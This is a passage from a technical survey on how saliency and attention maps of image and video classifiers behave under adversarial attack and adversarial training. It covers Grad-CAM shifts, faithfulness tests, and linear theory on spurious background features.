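| Concert hall | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner logo | 0 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Class score | 12 | 12 | 3 | 18 |

The attack changes the label from "playing violin" to "playing baseball" by adding evidence for baseball at the logo. The violin map does not change. But a researcher who maps the predicted label each time will compare the violin map before the attack with the baseball map after it, and will see attention shift from the violinist to the logo.

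A real change can also fail to show in a displayed map. Suppose the attack instead divided every value in the violin map by five. The violin score would fall to 2.4, below baseball's 3, and the label would change. But software usually rescales a map to its brightest cell before displaying it, so the violin map would look the same as before.

In a 2016 paper, Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until the image network VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. They present this as robustness of Grad-CAM to adversarial noise. But it is a drawback for anyone trying to explain the error, because the maps for the true classes looked normal when the network gave those classes almost no probability.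 The evidence comes from a single photograph.

### Measurements of the shift

The largest sample comes from Wu, Sang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*. They attacked the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that Inception v3, a convolutional network, had classified correctly. The attack took one step towards the least likely label and changed the prediction for 74.1% of the images. They then compared the brightest cells of the 8-by-8 Grad-CAM map before and after the attack, measuring overlap as the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either.

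| Cells kept, out of 64 | Overlap when the attack failed | Overlap when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.393 |
| 10 | 0.677 | 0.490 |
| 20 | 0.766 | 0.609 |
| 30 | 0.807 | 0.676 |

With five cells, these averages correspond to roughly 2.8 shared cells after a successful attack and 3.6 after a failed one. Two random sets of five would share 0.4 cells on average. The map changes more when the attack succeeds, but even then more than half of its brightest cells remain among the brightest on average. LIME, a method that hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the results, also showed less overlap after successful attacks (0.138) than after failed ones (0.212) for the top eight regions.

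Some of this difference may come from the choice of which class to map. Wu and colleagues describe the map as support for the network's most confident output, but their formula does not specify a class. If they mapped the predicted label on attacked images too, they compared maps of two different classes whenever an attack succeeded and maps of the same class whenever it failed. Even with the class held fixed, a perturbation that strongly disturbs the features could move the map and change the label without either causing the other.

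Wu and colleagues also found that images whose original map fitted the object poorly were easier to attack. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of the 5,857 images where the overlap between the map and the object's box was below 0.5. This would be consistent with reliance on the surroundings making a network vulnerable, but small objects could explain both the poor fit and the vulnerability.

Li, Feng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, describe their maps as evidence for the correct label, which avoids the problem of switching classes. In their VGG-16 examples, the map moves off a lorikeet, which the network then misclassifies as a black swan, but stays on a mastiff, which the network still classifies correctly. Maps from DenseNet and ResNet-50 also shift or shrink, and PGD attacks with more steps move them further. A map for the true class can therefore move under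 attack, as it does for the lorikeet, or stay in place, as it does for the boxer. Neither group counted how often each happens.

*Improve Video Representation with Temporal Adversarial Augmentation* (Duan, Fan and colleagues, 2023) sums a video attention map's values within each frame to show how they are spread over time. In its published example, an ordinary adversarial perturbation barely changes this spread, while a perturbation optimised to move the map changes it strongly. Raising the classification loss therefore does not require moving the map from frame to frame, although the map may still move within frames.

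### Training a network to keep its map in place

If the shift causes the error, preventing it should keep the predicted label correct. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding two terms to the loss in adversarial training. One penalises differences between the attention maps of an image and its attacked version. The other rewards the network for changing its prediction when the area highlighted by the map is hidden, which discourages it from using evidence outside that area.

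Li, Feng and colleagues used a second network as a teacher. The teacher has ordinary training and sees only the unaltered image $X$. The network in training, the student, must match the teacher's map on both $X$ and the attacked image $X+\delta$:

$$L_{\text{map}}=\|m_T(X)-m_S(X+\delta)\|_2+\|m_T(X)-m_S(X)\|_2 ,$$

where $m_T$ and $m_S$ are the maps of teacher and student. They also added logit pairing, which trains a network to give an image and its attacked version similar class scores. The fairest comparison for their method is therefore with logit pairing alone. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the base method, and the second is for the same method with the map terms added. PGD ran for 100 steps in the tests by Wu and colleagues and for 20 in those by Li, Feng and colleagues.

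| Study and dataset | Base method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 83.36% → 83.62% | 44.72% → 48.49% |
| Wu, CIFAR-10 | Logit pairing | 82.80% → 80.50% | 48.60% → 51.99% |
| Wu, ImageNet | Adversarial training | 55.37% → 46.48% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Wu, ImageNet | Logit pairing | 50.68% → 47.06% | 9.94% → 12.59% |
| Li, Feng, CIFAR-10 | Logit pairing | 86.52% → 91.89% | 46.28% → 63.81% |
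| Li, Feng, CIFAR-100 | Logit pairing | 66.04% → 76.22% | 26.60% → 28.72% |

The map terms improved accuracy under PGD in every row, by 1 to 18 points. The budget was 8 levels on the two CIFAR datasets and 16 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the network trained adversarially with the map terms had 18.05% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 0.28% without them. But an attacker can choose PGD instead, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 1.3%.

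The 63.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well above the best earlier figure that Li, Feng and colleagues cite, 51.59%. In tests of up to 100 steps, accuracy also declined more gradually than with ordinary adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 result is less secure because accuracy fell from 35.03% after 10 steps of PGD to 28.72% after 20, while the network with logit pairing alone lost less than a percentage point. A longer attack could erase the remaining 2-point lead. All these attacks use gradients, and one that doesn't might lower accuracy further.

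It is also unclear whether the map's location protects the label. In a network that averages its last feature maps, the true class's score depends largely on the values in that class's map, so a loss that holds the map fixed also holds the score roughly fixed, wherever its bright region lies. A useful control would keep the map's total constant while letting the bright region move. Li, Feng and colleagues add the map term and logit pairing one at a time in a picture-only comparison, but they do not give separate accuracies.

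Wu and colleagues also tested the reverse, adding a term to the attack that pushes the attention map away from its original place. Under three steps of PGD with a budget of 4 levels, the added term lowered accuracy from 13.6% to 10.8%. Like the attention term in the attack on medical scans, it helped the attacker, but the attack mostly succeeded without it.

When a model is trained on its saliency maps, the image regions it relies on can change too. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tests a vision-language model trained with a reward for aligning its saliency maps. Random noise on the foreground of still images lowered this model's accuracy more than the original model's, while noise on the background lowered it less. Random noise is much weaker than an optimised perturbation, so the result does not show that the trained model resists off-object attacks.

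### Holding attention fixed over the frames of a video

The clearest video result concerns self-attention weights rather than saliency maps. In *Can't Fool Me*, Choudhary, Goyal and Sahu (2021) trained a small transformer on YouTube-8M, a collection of millions of videos that can each have several labels. Their method, A-ART, combines adversarial training with a penalty on any difference between the attention weights for a video and those for its attacked version.

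They score the networks by global average precision, or GAP. To compute it, the evaluator puts the predictions for all videos into one list, sorted by confidence, and takes

$$\text{GAP}=\sum_i p(i)\,\Delta r(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of the first $i$ predictions that are right and $\Delta r(i)$ is the share of all correct labels that prediction $i$ adds. Suppose there are three correct labels and the list runs right, right, wrong, right. The precision at the right answers is 1, 1 and 3/4, which averages to a GAP of 92%. If the wrong answer comes first instead, the values are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and GAP drops to 64%. Confident mistakes are therefore costly.

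| Training | GAP, original videos | GAP, attacked videos | Top label correct, attacked videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.97% | 72.89% | 81.74% |
| Adversarial | 92.38% | 81.97% | 88.22% |
| A-ART | 92.00% | 91.04% | 93.99% |

A-ART lost only 1 point of GAP under attack, but on a subset of finance videos its GAP fell from 79.86% to 71.48%. The single-step attack was also mild, since even the ordinary network kept a correct top label for about 82% of attacked videos. Choudhary and colleagues also used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and A-ART again withstood larger changes than the other two networks.

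The mean squared change in the attention weights fell from $4\times10^{-5}$ with adversarial training to $3\times10^{-8}$ with A-ART. The root-mean-square change therefore fell from about 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 37. Some of this drop may come from A-ART spreading attention more evenly across frames. In the clip shown by Choudhary and colleagues, the largest weight on any frame is about ten times smaller under A-ART. If the weights are nearly equal, the layer almost averages the frames, and an attacker has little attention to redirect. The gain in robustness could then come from spreading attention over more frames instead of keeping it on the right ones.

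These attention weights compare whole frames, so they don't distinguish the performer from the background. The attack changes features that other networks had already extracted from each frame's picture and sound. The experiment supports stabilising attention as a defence for video, but it doesn't show whether attention to regions within a frame matters in the same way.

### Explanations that are themselves adversarial

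Another way to explain a video classifier is to search for the smallest part of a clip that preserves its prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues do this with a mask $P$ that keeps a share $v$ of the clip's $N$ pixels and blurs the rest:

$$P^*=\arg\max_{P:\ \text{sum}(P)=vN}\ p_c\big(P\odot X+(1-P)\odot \text{blur}(X)\big),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Unlike Grad-CAM, this method alters the clip and runs the network again, so it measures an effect on the prediction. But the search closely resembles an adversarial attack. It may find a scattered pattern of sharp and blurred pixels that happens to trigger the class, and the resulting map would then highlight regions that contain no real evidence.

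The usual precaution is to allow only smooth masks, because scattered patterns need fine detail. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, an earlier paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, explains that smoothing each frame separately is not enough for video, because the mask can still change abruptly between frames. They therefore optimise a mask at a seventh of the frame's height and width, enlarge it smoothly, and add a loss term that gathers the kept pixels into small ellipsoids spanning several frames.

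The insertion test for the maps starts with a blank clip, adds pixels in order of importance, and records the average probability of the correct class. The term for smoothness over time raised the score from 0.761 to 0.805 for R(2+1)D on UCF101. In some clips, 5% of the pixels were enough to give the correct class a high probability, and for basketball the most useful region could be the backboard instead of the player. Such a region is sufficient for the label when the rest of the clip is blurred, but the network may not need it when the player is visible.

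### Tests of whether a map is faithful

A faithful map highlights what influences the network's output. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, which measure that influence directly. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. This was higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values, but too low for Grad-CAM maps to replace direct measurement.

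Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a more basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replacing a network's trained parameters with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and checking whether the maps changed. A second test compares the maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not depend on the parameters or the training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method can also pass and still highlight the wrong region, because the tests require only that the map respond to training.

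Deletion and insertion tests come closer to measuring reliance. A deletion test removes the highlighted pixels first, and the score should fall quickly if the classifier relies on them. Li, Wang and colleagues found this test unreliable for video, because scattered holes can act as an adversarial input. Deleting pixels in random order lowered the score faster than deleting them in the order given by the Grad-CAM map, although the randomly damaged clip was easier for a person to recognise. Insertion tests ranked the attribution methods much more consistently across clips.

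Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a related problem in a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they replaced deleted patches with black, the best method scored 0.346 and random order scored 0.355, where lower is better. When they instead removed the patches from the attention computation, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The black patches apparently disrupted the network so much that the order of removal hardly mattered. The choice of class also mattered, since averaging Grad-CAM maps over all classes worsened the score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for random order.

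Other tests can favour a method by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test of whether the values assigned to all features add up to the change in the output. Some methods guarantee this, so they pass automatically.

The newest video work adds controls that don't depend on the clip or the network. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, studied VideoMamba, which reads a clip's tokens in sequence and keeps a running summary. On Something-Something V2, a dataset of people handling objects, a map that always highlights the centre of the frame scored 0.101 on the difference between insertion and deletion. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 0.281, and the best method scored 0.451. A map that contains no information about the network therefore scored about a third as much as Layer-CAM. These scores also include deletion, which has the weakness that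 Li, Wang and colleagues identified.

Layer-CAM did worse on timing, giving the first frame the most importance in 86.7% of 300 Kinetics-400 clips, compared with 6.2% by chance. This is probably because one of VideoMamba's two scans runs backwards and reaches the first frame just before the classifier reads the summary. Trędowicz and colleagues' proposed method, which traces the summary back to individual tokens, reduced the figure to 28.0%. A bright region can therefore reflect the order in which a network processes a clip, even if the action happens elsewhere.

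An attention map can suggest which region carried an attack, but confirming this requires changing that region. After an attack on the whole frame, a researcher could restore the original pixels in the region that became bright on the map, and in a separate trial remove an equal amount of perturbation elsewhere. If only the first trial restores the correct label, the attack depended on the highlighted region. None of the studies of shifting attention reports this test.

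## Theory: when adversarial training increases reliance on the background

Adversarial training can make a model rely on spurious features that add no information beyond the core features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed this for linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. Their theory concerns abstract features, not images or video, but the core features can stand for the violinist and the spurious ones for the concert hall.

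### The loss under attack

The input $X$ is a list of numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The label is also a number,

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W ,$$

where $W$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ is zero on every spurious feature. The spurious features correlate with the label only through the core ones. A model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\langle X,\theta\rangle$. Without an attack the best weights are $\theta^{\text{opt}}$, so ordinary training with unlimited data would ignore the spurious features.

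Adversarial training instead minimises the average squared error after the worst change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. Theorem 1 gives this loss as

$$L=c_2s^2+\big(c_1s+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad s^2=(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^{\top}\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the root mean squared error without an attack, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$. The dual norm $\|\theta\|_q$, with $1/p+1/q=1$, measures how far an attacker can push the prediction. It is the Euclidean length of $\theta$ for an $\ell_2$ attack, the sum of the weights' absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and the largest of those absolute values for an $\ell_1$ attack.

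The proof has three steps:

1. Let $v=Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle$ be the error without an attack. A perturbation changes the prediction by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$. By Hölder's inequality this is at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, and some $\delta$ reaches that limit.
2. The attacker can choose the sign of $\delta$ so that the change adds to the error. The worst squared error is therefore $(|v|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q)^2$.
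3. Since $v$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the average of $v^2$ is $s^2$ and the average of $|v|$ is $c_1s$. Expanding the square and averaging gives $s^2+2c_1\epsilon s\|\theta\|_q+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$, which equals the expression in the theorem.

The loss is convex in $\theta$, so a local minimum is also the global one.

### Why spreading the weight can help

Moayeri and colleagues explain the result as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model uses only core features, the attacker uses the whole budget on them, and the untouched spurious features become worth using. The reverse holds if the model uses only spurious features. The best model therefore uses both, which forces the attacker to divide the budget. This reasoning works for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets, but not for $\ell_\infty$ budgets, because there the attacker can change every feature by $\epsilon$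 at once.

In an invented example, a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The label is the core feature plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Squared error without attack | Loss under $\ell_2$ attack | Loss under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| (0.93, 0) | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
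| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.044 | 0.269 | 0.397 |
| (0.6, 0.1), spurious feature three times as large | 0.044 | 0.238 | 0.284 |

The best core-only weight under attack is about 0.93. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, a mix with weight 0.6 on the core feature and 0.3 on the spurious feature does better, despite a larger error without an attack, because its weight vector has a length of only 0.67. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the effect depends on the sum of the weights, which is 0.9 for the mix, and the mix does worse than the core-only weight. If the spurious feature is three times as large, a third of its weight gives the same predictions. The sum then falls to 0.7, and the mix does better again.

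The formula also gives a general rule for two features. Adding a small weight $b$ on the spurious feature to the best core-only solution reduces the error in proportion to $b$ but increases the $\ell_2$ length only in proportion to $b^2$. Some spurious weight therefore always helps. Under $\ell_\infty$, a unit of weight adds the same penalty on either feature, so spurious weight helps only if the spurious feature's correlation with the core feature, times its relative scale, exceeds 1. In the example, the spurious feature must be more than 1.11 times as large as the core feature. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) likewise finds that $\ell_\infty$ attacks lead to sparse solutions, with many weights at zero.

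Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for five features, two of them core. As the attack budget grew, the spurious features' share of the summed squared weights rose under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it rose only after they enlarged the spurious features. They then used random noise to break the correlations. This harmed a model trained on all five features more than one trained only on the core features, even in cases where the five-feature model had started with the lower loss.

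### Do spurious features cause adversarial vulnerability?

A competing account predicts that adversarial training reduces reliance on the background. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, divide the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which does not. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability originates in the correlations networks learn between style and label, which attackers exploit. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the vulnerability to a lack of causal understanding, and *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) suggests background features as one possible source. If spurious features were the whole cause, training that removes the vulnerability should also remove the reliance on them.

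The linear model is a counterexample. The weights (1, 0) ignore the spurious feature, yet an attack raises the loss from 0.010 to 0.340. Giving the spurious feature some weight lowers the loss under an $\ell_2$ attack.

Part of the dispute comes from treating "spurious" and "non-robust" as synonyms, as *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) does. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature $f$ as useful if it correlates with the label $y$, and as robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

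$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A feature can meet both conditions without determining the label. The green of a baseball field is spurious but robust, since a change of a few grey levels cannot hide it. The fine grain of a violin's wood belongs to the object but may be easy to disturb. Adversarial training should therefore discourage the classifier from using the wood grain but not the green of the field.

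Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images until a network assigned them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network did well on ordinary test images, so the perturbations contained patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues cite this result to support their account, but it doesn't show whether the patterns belong to style or content, because predictive patterns on the object itself would produce the same result.

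Moayeri and colleagues also tested the competing account on CIFAR-10 images. They raised the red channel by a quarter of its range for most images in five classes, and the green channel for most images in the other five. Strengthening the link between colour and class made ordinarily trained networks more accurate, and the gain was up to four times as large under attack as without one. The colours remained linked to the classes at test time, and a small perturbation would probably struggle to undo such a large shift. Moayeri and colleagues accept that other spurious features may cause vulnerability.

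In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) held that adversarial training favours intrinsic features over spurious ones, but their first experiment gave little support for this claim. Ordinary adversarial training raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 71.2% across four image collections whose test pictures differ from the training pictures in style or setting.

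### When adversarial training reduces the reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) dispute how general the harm is. They study a linear classifier whose inputs are a noisy core feature and a noisy spurious feature. A feature is more separable when the means of its two clusters are further apart relative to the noise. To keep the mathematics manageable, they train one classifier on clean data, perturb the data to attack it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data.

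The two classifiers were compared on balanced data, where the spurious feature carries no information. With a small $\ell_\infty$ budget, the second classifier did better when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was more separable than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations made the second classifier worse.

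A simplified calculation suggests why the strength of the correlation matters. Suppose the core and spurious features each have mean 1 when they agree with the label and −1 when they disagree, and the perturbation moves each by 0.1 against the label. The core feature, which always agrees with the label, has an average agreement of 1, which falls to 0.9, a loss of a tenth. A spurious feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time has an average of 0.5, which falls to 0.4, a loss of a fifth. At 95% agreement, its average falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a loss of only a ninth.

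The 2022 and 2026 results are compatible because ordinary training has different effects in their two models. In the regression of Moayeri and colleagues, ordinary training puts no weight on spurious features, so adversarial training can only increase that weight. In the 2026 model, the core feature is noisy and the spurious one provides extra evidence, so ordinary training already uses it. Video classifiers resemble the 2026 model, since they relied heavily on scenery after ordinary training in the background-swap tests. Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed the pattern with perturbations renewed at every training step, but only on synthetic data with two features.

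### Reliance without an attacker

The same regression setting can produce spurious reliance without an attack. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, add a ridge penalty, $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$, which discourages large weights. With enough data and no penalty, the model learns no spurious correlation on average. A moderate penalty makes it learn one, while a very large penalty shrinks every prediction towards zero. Given enough data, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where spurious reliance still increases with the penalty.

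The $\ell_2$ loss contains the term $\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$, which is a ridge penalty. In the worked example, a ridge penalty of $\epsilon^2=0.25$ with no attacker gives weights of about (0.58, 0.30), almost the same as the mix that beat the core-only model. Much of the attack's effect in Theorem 1 therefore comes from penalizing large weights.

Bombari and Mondelli also study a wide network with a fixed random first layer and a nonlinear activation. They prove that it predicts almost exactly like a linear model with a ridge penalty, even when it is trained without one. But because its first layer is fixed, the network cannot learn new features, and learning features is a central part of training a video classifier.

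### Testing the assumptions

Theory for networks that learn features supports the idea that adversarial training selects for robustness. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves, for a simplified classification problem, that ordinary training mainly learns non-robust features. It also proves that adversarial training suppresses these features and strengthens robust ones. In the toy models of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training dropped exactly the features designed to be non-robust, even in settings where ordinary training kept every feature.

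These results don't separate core from spurious features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) separates them in a nonlinear task and proves that a simple spurious feature dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible, but it analyses ordinary training. None of these proofs covers adversarial training of a network that learns features from data with distinct core and spurious features.

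The linear model also assumes that core and spurious features are separate. Moayeri and colleagues note that this assumption fails when, for example, the colour of the object itself is spurious. In video, the split between object and background may not match the split between core and spurious features, as with the water under the surfer. Most late features in a convolutional network depend on both the object and the background.

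Real features also combine many pixels, which affects how the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets compare. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move the average brightness of a region by $\epsilon$ whatever its size, but an $\ell_2$ attacker can move it only by $\epsilon/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. If the background has three times as many pixels as the violinist, an $\ell_2$ attacker can move the violinist's average $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, times as far as the background's. A network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks might therefore rely especially on large uniform scenery. This is an inference from the formula, but it agrees in direction with Moayeri and colleagues' tests of twenty image networks, where $\ell_2$ training increased background reliance more than $\ell_\infty$ training did.

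### If training attacks touch only the background

Theorem 1 lets the attacker change both groups of features. What follows if the attacker can change only the spurious group $S$ is an inference from its proof, not a published result. Only the spurious weights $\theta_S$ then count towards the attacker's reach:

$$L=c_2s^2+\big(c_1s+\epsilon\|\theta_S\|_q\big)^2 .$$

The weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ now give the lowest possible loss for every norm and budget, because the attacker cannot raise their loss. In the worked example, (1, 0) has a loss of 0.010 and (0.6, 0.3) has a loss of 0.117, so training no longer favors mixing the features. However, this does not protect the core feature, and an attack on it would still raise the loss to 0.340.

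Ordinary training would reach the same weights in this model. Background-only attacks would improve on it only where the scenery adds real evidence. Suppose a single background feature has standard deviation $\sigma$, and its correlation with the errors of the best core-only model is $r$. A small weight $b$ on this feature lowers the squared error by about $2rs\sigma b$ and adds about $2c_1\epsilon sb$ through the attack. The best weight is therefore exactly zero when

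$$\epsilon\ge\frac{r\sigma}{c_1}\approx1.25\,r\sigma .$$

A model trained against faint attacks would therefore still use strong cues. If the average colour of the scenery varies with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 levels removes the cue only when $r$ is below about 0.13.

A related result comes from strategic classification, where people alter their own features to get a better decision. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that classifiers using only causal features lose some information but have the advantage when people can easily make large changes to spurious features. An attacker confined to the background is the extreme case, because they cannot change the core features at all.

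Sharing one perturbation among many images may also direct the training penalty towards the background, without a mask. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary adversarial training approximately penalises the average size of the loss gradient, while a perturbation shared across a set of images penalises the size of the average gradient. If an object pixel has gradients of +1 and −1 in two images, they cancel in the average, but a patch of grass with a gradient of +1 in both is still fully penalised.

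Wang, Wang and colleagues support shared perturbations with a theorem about the ratio of spurious to core influence in a linear classifier. Under ordinary training, a lower bound on this ratio rises as the spurious correlation gets stronger, and under certain conditions shared perturbations keep the bound from rising. But a lower bound only limits how small the ratio can be, so the theorem doesn't prove that reliance on spurious features falls.

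## Experiments on adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained image networks tend to have saliency maps that follow the object more clearly than those of ordinary networks, but they often lose more accuracy when researchers damage or replace the background. These findings are compatible because the clarity of a saliency map doesn't measure how much a network relies on the background. Both findings come from still images. Studies of adversarially trained video classifiers have measured resistance to attack, in one case to an attack on the edge of the frame, but not reliance on the background.

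### Why gradients come to resemble the picture

Etmann and his co-authors use plain gradient maps of the predicted class's score. In an ordinary network such a map looks like noise, while in a robust one outlines from the picture appear in it. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measure the resemblance by the alignment

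$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|},$$

where $x$ is the image and $\Psi$ the score of the predicted class. Dividing by the gradient's length means that only its direction counts.

For a linear classifier with two classes and the score $\langle x,z\rangle$, the gradient is $z$ everywhere, and the label changes when the score passes zero. The shortest perturbation that changes the label runs along $z$ and has length $|\langle x,z\rangle|/\|z\|$, which equals the alignment. An attacker therefore has to move the image further when the gradient resembles it more closely.

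The formula makes no distinction between object and background. Take an invented image with only two values, 3 for the violinist and 4 for the concert hall:

| Weights (violinist, hall) | Alignment, and smallest change that flips the label | Share of the score from the hall |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 64% |

The classifier that uses only the hall is more robust on this image, and better aligned, than the one that uses only the violinist. The best of the three uses both and takes most of its score from the hall. A well-aligned map resembles the whole image, including the background.

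Deep networks follow the linear rule only loosely. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of double backpropagation, which penalises large loss gradients to make a network more robust, without attacking it during training. Median alignment rose with median robustness. Within a single network, however, they saw no correlation between an image's robustness and its alignment, whereas on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, this correlation was strong. They attribute the difference to ImageNet networks being much further from linear. A clean map for one photograph is therefore not evidence that the network is robust on that photograph.

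### Larger shapes and less texture

Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, trained the image networks ResNet-50 and AlexNet on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training using a single-step attack. Guided Backpropagation maps outlined the main object for both versions of ResNet-50, but the robust version's maps left out fine texture such as a dog's hair or an insect's wing. Guided Backpropagation failed some of the sanity checks described earlier, but Itazuri and colleagues ran their own check with random parameters and found that the maps did change.

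They also altered the images and measured accuracy, which doesn't depend on any map. A median filter removes weak edges and keeps strong ones. After enough passes of this filter, the robust networks overtook the ordinary ones. Two other alterations gave opposite results for ResNet-50:

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.84% | 71.52% |
| Repainted with other textures | 6.90% | 11.08% |
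| Colours reversed | 32.36% | 23.26% |

The robust network did better than the ordinary one with false textures, although both did badly. When colours were reversed, the ordinary network kept 43% of its accuracy and the robust one kept 33%. Itazuri and colleagues describe these losses as similar, but the difference may mean that the robust network depends more on colour.

None of these tests separates the object from the background. Strong outlines and large areas of colour, such as the silhouette of a bird or the blue of a sky, occur in both.

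### Maps of skin lesions

It is clearer where a map ought to be bright in medical images, because the diagnosis depends on the lesion. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish three kinds of skin lesion, using 2,400 photographs. They compared the maps of ordinary and robust versions by eye, on images that the networks classified correctly. The robust networks' gradient maps were sharper and lay mostly inside the lesion. They also used integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a noise image to the photograph. On melanomas, these maps highlighted variation in colour, a common characteristic of the disease.

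Some maps clearly failed by highlighting hairs or dark areas of the picture, and others were noisy. For one image, the map from a network trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 mainly showed hairs, and the bright region moved to the lesion only at larger budgets. At budgets of 8 and above, the maps became very noisy. Networks that differed only in their training seed also had noticeably different maps.

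The occlusion maps matter most here because they measure how much a network relies on each patch. For the network trained with a budget of 4.5, the important patches lay on the lesion in every example. For networks trained with budgets of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the maps were incoherent. With Grad-CAM, the best budget was 1.5, and the maps for the other robust networks also highlighted the surrounding skin. Because the best budget differed between the two methods, picking the best-looking network separately for each will overestimate how reliably adversarial training directs a network to the lesion.

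### Swapping the background behind twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues followed their 2022 theorem on linear models with tests of twenty ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s adversarially trained on ImageNet, with five attack budgets for each combination of architecture and norm ($\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$). One test used ImageNet-9, a dataset in which Xiao and colleagues pasted objects from photographs onto other backgrounds. They define the background gap as the drop in accuracy from same-class backgrounds to random ones.

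The second test, Waterbirds, uses pictures of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, and the task is to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The scene matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer, so the test shows how readily a classifier built on those features learns to rely on the scene.

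| Test | Larger gap than the ordinary network, $\ell_2$ training | Larger gap than the ordinary network, $\ell_\infty$ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

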